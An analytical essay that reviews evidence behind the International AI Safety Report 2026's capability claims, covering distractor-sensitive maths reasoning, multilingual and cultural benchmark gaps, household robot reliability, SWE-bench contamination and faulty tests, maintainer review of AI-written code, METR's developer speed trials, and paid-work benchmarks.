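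Statisticians' objections to the study mostly concern a different result, a smaller drop when the researchers changed only names and numbers. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models. It also pointed out that the new numbers could be larger. One original problem had 62 toys in total, while its template allowed 100 to 500. Small models make more mistakes when they add larger numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and found a significant change in eight, four of which they could attribute to larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their result is not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

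None of this weakens the finding about irrelevant clauses. Długosz and colleagues did not test such clauses, and ICLR Blogposts confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse with them.

### Was the detail really irrelevant?

A more serious objection is that a sensible reader might think the extra clause matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new set, for which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 clauses. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept a bulk discount that didn't apply to the quantity in the question, but rejected a remark that the goods had cost €12 each last month. On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost zero to two points.

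The post presents this as evidence that the original findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o was the same version that lost 32 points in 2024, so its recovery must come from the choice of clauses.

If models tend to mistake a certain clause for a relevant one, GPT-5.5 may do the same and reject the clause as ambiguous, so the filter could remove exactly the cases that models find hard. A test of 117 questions could also miss a true drop of three or four points. Ambiguity probably explains part of the original result, but it can't explain the errors on the kiwi question, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

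Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the fault inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that processes text in 80 successive layers. They copied the model's internal state from one problem into another, layer by layer, and watched how the answer changed. Together with two other methods, this revealed four stages:

1. By layer 22, the model has dropped story details such as names.
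2. By layer 36, it has planned which operations to carry out.
3. By layer 40, it has put the problem's numbers into the plan.
4. By layer 80, it has computed the answer.

An irrelevant clause corrupted the second stage. In the kiwi problem, that would mean planning an unneeded subtraction. When Qu and Gomes amplified a small group of the model's components that worked against the wrong plan, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed, without new training. These results count against the simplest version of the claim that models only match patterns, because the model follows an orderly procedure in which one stage goes wrong. They also suggest that the failures aren't just reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

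*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested newer reasoning systems on AIME competition problems with the text altered in 13 ways, such as running the words vertically. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models fell to zero on the hardest alterations. This evidence is indirect, because scrambled text is a different obstacle from an irrelevant fact. The Report's sentence was true of the 2024 models it relied on. The best current systems are probably much harder to distract, at least in English, but the evidence is thin.

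### Maths in Bangla

Distractions caused more trouble in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% in accuracy on school maths problems after researchers added two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while ordinary models lost up to 41. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. Neither study tested the strongest systems of 2026, and some of the added details may have been ambiguous.

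*DAGGER* also allows a rough comparison between languages. Without distractions, Llama 3 8B solved 26.4% of the Bangla problems in MGSM, a set of GSM8K questions that translators put into several languages. Mirzadeh and colleagues report English GSM8K scores of 55.8% for the basic version of that model and 76.0% for the version trained to follow instructions. The prompts and exact questions differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points or more.

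### The evidence on 83 languages

The Report says that one evaluation across 83 languages found much lower performance in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. That evaluation, *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), combined 22 datasets and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. All these models were at least a generation old when the Report came out.

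One of the datasets tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Every model did best in English, slightly worse in Greek and German, and worse still in languages such as Hindi, Thai, Urdu and Swahili. Larger models generally handled languages with little digital text better. The finding about non-Latin scripts comes from MEGA, an earlier study by the same team, although some of the newer results agree with it.

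The figure of 83 languages overstates how thoroughly the team tested each model. PaLM 2, for example, supported only one of the African languages in a question-answering set, so the researchers left it out of that test. They also found that several models had probably seen some of the test data in training. This contamination makes the absolute scores unreliable and could widen or narrow the gap between languages, depending on which versions of a test the model had seen.

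### Street food in Ethiopia

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models' knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Native speakers helped write 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and usually five people from each place answered them. When asked what street food people like to eat, Americans mostly said hot dogs, while Ethiopians said chips or *qollo*, a roasted grain snack. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any local person's answer.

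Averaged over 16 models, the scores ranged from 79% for the United States to 12% for Ethiopia.

| Place | Language of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.2% |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.1% |
| Iran | Persian | 50.8% |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.9% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.2% |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.2% |

Bengio and colleagues quote the first and last of these figures as a gap in cultural knowledge, but leave out that the questions about Ethiopia were in Amharic. The 67-point difference therefore reflects both weak knowledge of Ethiopia and weak Amharic. Language matters, because the models did better on the Ethiopian questions when Myung and colleagues asked them in English. Culture matters too, because GPT-4, the best model in the test, scored about 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although both sets of questions were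 in Korean.

The scoring probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. A program scored the answers by comparing words, and Myung and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss correct answers in languages where words take many forms. But a set of multiple-choice questions, all in English, showed the same pattern. Reviewers judged nearly half of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypes, and one model said Azerbaijan's most famous basketball player was "Ruslan Cfrov", who does not exist.

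The claim in the Report's table is only that AI performs better in English than in languages with a much smaller digital presence. That is probably still true, since even a small gap would make it true. But the 79% and 12% are a poor guide to the current size of the gap, because they are averages over models from 2024 or earlier, many much weaker than GPT-4.

### From an instruction to a movement

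The table's last item in this group is useful robotic work, such as housework. Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which developers usually make by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots at work. If someone tells the robot to clear the table, it goes through a loop like this:

1. Cameras take pictures of the room, and an encoder turns them into tokens. The model processes these together with the instruction and the current position of the robot's joints.
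2. The model settles on an immediate goal, such as picking up the nearest plate. Some models write this goal out in words, while others go straight to the movement.
3. The model produces a series of numbers that tell the motors where to move the arm and gripper over the next moment.
4. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

The repeated pictures let the robot correct itself if, for example, the plate slips. But the model has to judge distance and shape from those pictures, and vision-language models are unreliable at spatial reasoning. Training data is also harder to get than it is for text, because the internet contains a lot of writing about washing up but very few records of the joint movements involved.

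The Report's two examples are π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence (*π0.5*, 2025), and Google's Gemini Robotics (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). According to Bengio and colleagues, under controlled conditions such systems could follow a simple command like "clean the kitchen" through a series of physical steps in a room they had not seen before. They still did badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events.

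This is slightly at odds with the statement in the table that AI cannot do useful household work, since cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen sounds useful. The difference is reliability. A robot that handles each dish correctly 98% of the time and puts away 20 dishes an evening will have an accident on about one evening in three, and some accidents, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

Reliability is also expensive to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, because

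0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A video of a robot cleaning one kitchen shows that it can do the job, but not how often it fails. Testing it in 300 kitchens at half an hour each takes 150 hours of robot time, and the kitchens should vary. A software test of the same size can run on many computers at once.

The item was a fair summary of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, but both date from spring 2025, so their limits can't show what household robots can do in December 2026. Progress in maths and coding can't show this either, because better planning doesn't stop a gripper from dropping a plate. The most useful evidence would be a count of every attempt, including the failed ones, in ordinary homes that the developers had not prepared.

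## Checking whether test scores carry over to real work

Bengio and colleagues' main reservation about the progress they describe is the evaluation gap, the difference between how AI systems perform on tests and in real use. Coding is the best place to check it, because researchers have compared test scores with the opinions of working programmers and with the time programmers take to finish tasks.

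### How SWE-bench Verified scores a code change

The benchmark's 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each began as an issue, a bug report or request that someone posted on the project's public page and a programmer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that the issue goes away. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, both hidden from the model:

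- Tests of the fix, which fail on the old code and pass once someone has resolved the issue.
- Regression tests, which pass both before and after, and so reveal whether the change has broken something else.

A change counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both sets.

In one of the issues, Django, a tool for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The original fix changed the pattern that usernames have to match. A test of the fix would submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it, while a regression test would check that Django still accepts an ordinary name. Neither test measures whether another programmer could read the new code or would want it in the project.

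The Key Update of October 2025 reported that leading models scored above 60% on this benchmark. OpenAI reports that the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog that cites an independent measurement by Vals AI.

Some of the difference between published scores comes from the test setup rather than the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffolding and raised its token limits.

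### Remembered fixes and faulty tests

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of faulty tests. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that weren't in the issue. One issue was a request for support for type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds, in a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name the programmer who wrote the original fix happened to choose, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

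In another 26 cases, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. For example, one original change fixed three issues in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Faulty tests like these lower the score of a model that works only from the description. They inflate scores when combined with data contamination, because a model that saw the original fix during training may remember the name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1.

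To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the username bug, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. But these results don't show how much of a model's score comes from memory.

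The audit does allow a rough check on the newest scores. If 82 problems are faulty, 418 are left. Claude Fable 5's 95% corresponds to 475 solved problems, so it must have solved at least

475 − 418 = 57

of the faulty ones, or about 70%. The engineers described these as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. They may have been too pessimistic, since a good programmer can sometimes guess a project's naming habits. Otherwise the model probably remembered something. In either case, the rise from 81% to 95% is weak evidence that models have become better programmers.

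OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire this benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models and published examples that anyone can compare with the original code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these faults make the benchmark too easy. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

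### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In an open-source project, programmers called maintainers decide which changes to merge, or add to the official code. Their approval is a more realistic standard than passing a set of tests, because they have to keep working with the code they accept.

METR first looked into this in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects and reviewed the code the model wrote. The model's changes passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none was good enough to merge as it stood. The usual problems were missing tests, poor formatting and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time needed to do the task from scratch. The model's work therefore had some value, but much less than its test results suggested.

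That study was small, and METR's staff were judging other people's projects. In a larger study, published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes. They accepted only 68% of these, although every one had been good enough to enter the project at the time. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human one. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is

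34 / 68 = 50%

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points below the benchmark's. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 55% to 81%. The model in the example would score 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. But the gap is so large that this uncertainty is unlikely to explain all of it.

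The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had not detected. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The later Anthropic models made fewer of the serious mistakes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. A benchmark that records only whether the tests passed would have shown almost none of that second improvement.

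METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore the lack of new tests in the models' changes, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

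The human changes were also much larger in the August study, averaging more than 500 lines compared with about 17 in the March study. That is one plausible reason why the maintainers accepted some of the models' changes in March while METR found none it could merge in August.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Programmers can correct AI-written code, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that AI tools are useless. Timing people with and without the tools, as METR did between February and June 2025, tests directly whether they help.

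Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that they planned to do on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The tasks typically took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tools they liked, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the same people worked under both conditions and the tasks were assigned at random, neither skill nor the choice of tasks should have favoured one condition.

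Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. A slowdown is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. One likely cause is that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and rejecting the others took time. Another is that they already knew their code very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

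Their misjudgment of their own speed may matter more than the 19%, because it casts doubt on every figure based on users' own estimates of the time AI saves them, including the seven hours a week that scientists reported. People may find the work easier with AI and mistake that for working faster.

The trial was never a measure of programmers in general. It covered sixteen people, an unusual kind of project and models that were soon out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February:

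| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer estimates point to a speedup, but both are also compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

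Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Without AI, eight of them would also take two hours and the other two would take 20 hours each. The ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If the developer leaves out the two 20-hour tasks, the experiment measures no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, which makes their recorded times less reliable. METR thinks the estimates understate the benefit and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

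The February update therefore removes the main reason for quoting the 19% as if it described current tools, but it doesn't provide a good number to replace it. It also shows that recruiting for later studies will get harder as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to give them up for half their tasks.

### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 test paid work beyond coding. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real freelance assignments. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists architecture, game development and video animation among the fields covered.

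In both tests, human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. The best agents scored close to 50% on one test and close to zero on the other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Human time per item | About 7 hours | More than 25 hours |
| Judges | Professionals in the same field, who don't know which work is the AI's | Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety |
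| Success | The judge prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | The AI's work is at least as good as the professional's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

The definitions of success are too similar to explain the difference at launch. Length can explain a good deal of it. A 25-hour project is about three and a half times as long as a seven-hour task. If an agent had a 47.6% chance of doing each seven-hour stretch well enough, and one bad stretch spoiled the project, its chance of success would be

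0.476^3.6 ≈ 0.07

or 7%. The stretches of a real project are not independent, but this rough figure is already much closer to 2.5% than to 47.6%.

The type of work probably explains most of the remaining difference. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce fairly easily. Architectural drawings and animated videos require specialised software and visual judgement, and the models' spatial errors harm this work more.

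By 2026, length could explain less of the gap. The same calculation with 83% gives about 51%, far above the 15.8% a newer model achieved on the freelance projects. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different models with different scaffolding, but it suggests that agents have improved faster at ordinary office documents than at the broader range of work that clients buy from freelancers.

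Even so, progress on the freelance projects has been quick. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, both above the earlier record of 4.17%. The 15.8% score represents 38 of 240 projects, up from six at launch. (The Decoder reports 16.1% for the same model, which does not correspond to a whole number of projects.) Some of the gain comes from stronger scaffolding, which the first models did not have.

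GDPval's percentages count ties as successes, so a model that matched professionals would score somewhat above 50%, depending on the number of ties. For example, if the AI's work and the professional's were equally good and judges called a tie in 10% of comparisons, the AI would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%. GPT-5.4 scored 83%, well above parity. OpenAI built the test and sells models that do well on it, though a competitor's model ranked first at launch.

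Even a perfect score on these tests would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that progress on them should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to indicate full automation. The benchmark's designers have already settled what the client wants and collected the files, whereas a freelancer might spend a good part of a project doing that and revising the work after the client changes their mind.

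### OpenAI's count of its own agents' work

AI companies can avoid this problem by tracking what happens to the work their employees actually delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the agents its researchers use, and is the source of the estimate that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds the figures for longer tasks, which allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. The lower half of this table comes from treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting METR's type of curve to their success rates.

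| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The length of task that agents finish half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length they finish 80% of the time hardly changed. These estimates are uncertain because a curve through two points is unreliable and the 80% horizons are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data, also found that the company's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

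A doubling time of 3.6 months would mean nearly fourfold growth on METR's tasks over the same seven months. If so, agents improved quickly at real research work, but the gap between that work and METR's tasks still widened. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reported weaker results on its employees' tasks than on METR's easier-to-check ones, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

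Success also depended heavily on the type of task. From the start of August to 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. EconoTimes gives no task lengths for these figures, so the serving tasks may have been longer. They may also have been harder because serving code has to be fast as well as correct and has to fit into a large existing system, while someone monitoring a training run watches for known signs of trouble.

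OpenAI measured its own agents on its own work, and no outsider has access to the tasks. It also had to estimate how long a person would have taken and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an incentive to present them well, but it seems unlikely to have invented a success rate as low as 25%.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. As they learn to trust the agents, they may hand over harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks the agents do well and stop delegating the others, which would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI therefore warns that the rise from 23% to 46% does not isolate a change in capability.

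An agent that needs help can still be worth having. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. Because of METR's trial, programmers' opinions of how much AI helps are not strong evidence. But these researchers see the results of far more agent work than METR's developers did in early 2025, and the tools are much better.

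### Where the gap has narrowed

Since the Report, agents have become much better at real work that is self-contained and has a clear result. They now match professionals on most of GDPval's tasks and succeed at about six times as many freelance projects as in late 2025. The gap has narrowed most where a person supplies everything the agent needs and can tell quickly whether the result is good.

Whether test scores carry over to real work is harder to judge for coding. METR's maintainers reviewed no work from models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we don't know whether they would accept more of the work of a model that scores 95%. Newer models very probably write tidier code, since quality was already improving in 2025. But SWE-bench Verified has become such a poor measure that flaws in the test now account for part of the remaining gap. OpenAI's figures suggest that unaided agents still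 fail more often than they succeed on longer jobs in a large company's code.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 was therefore right to treat test scores with caution, and that caution still applies to whole projects. An agent that fails five out of six freelance assignments cannot replace the freelancer, even if it does better than professionals on shorter tasks.

Work that depends on judgement has also improved, from a low starting point. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish because people must judge each result and don't always agree.
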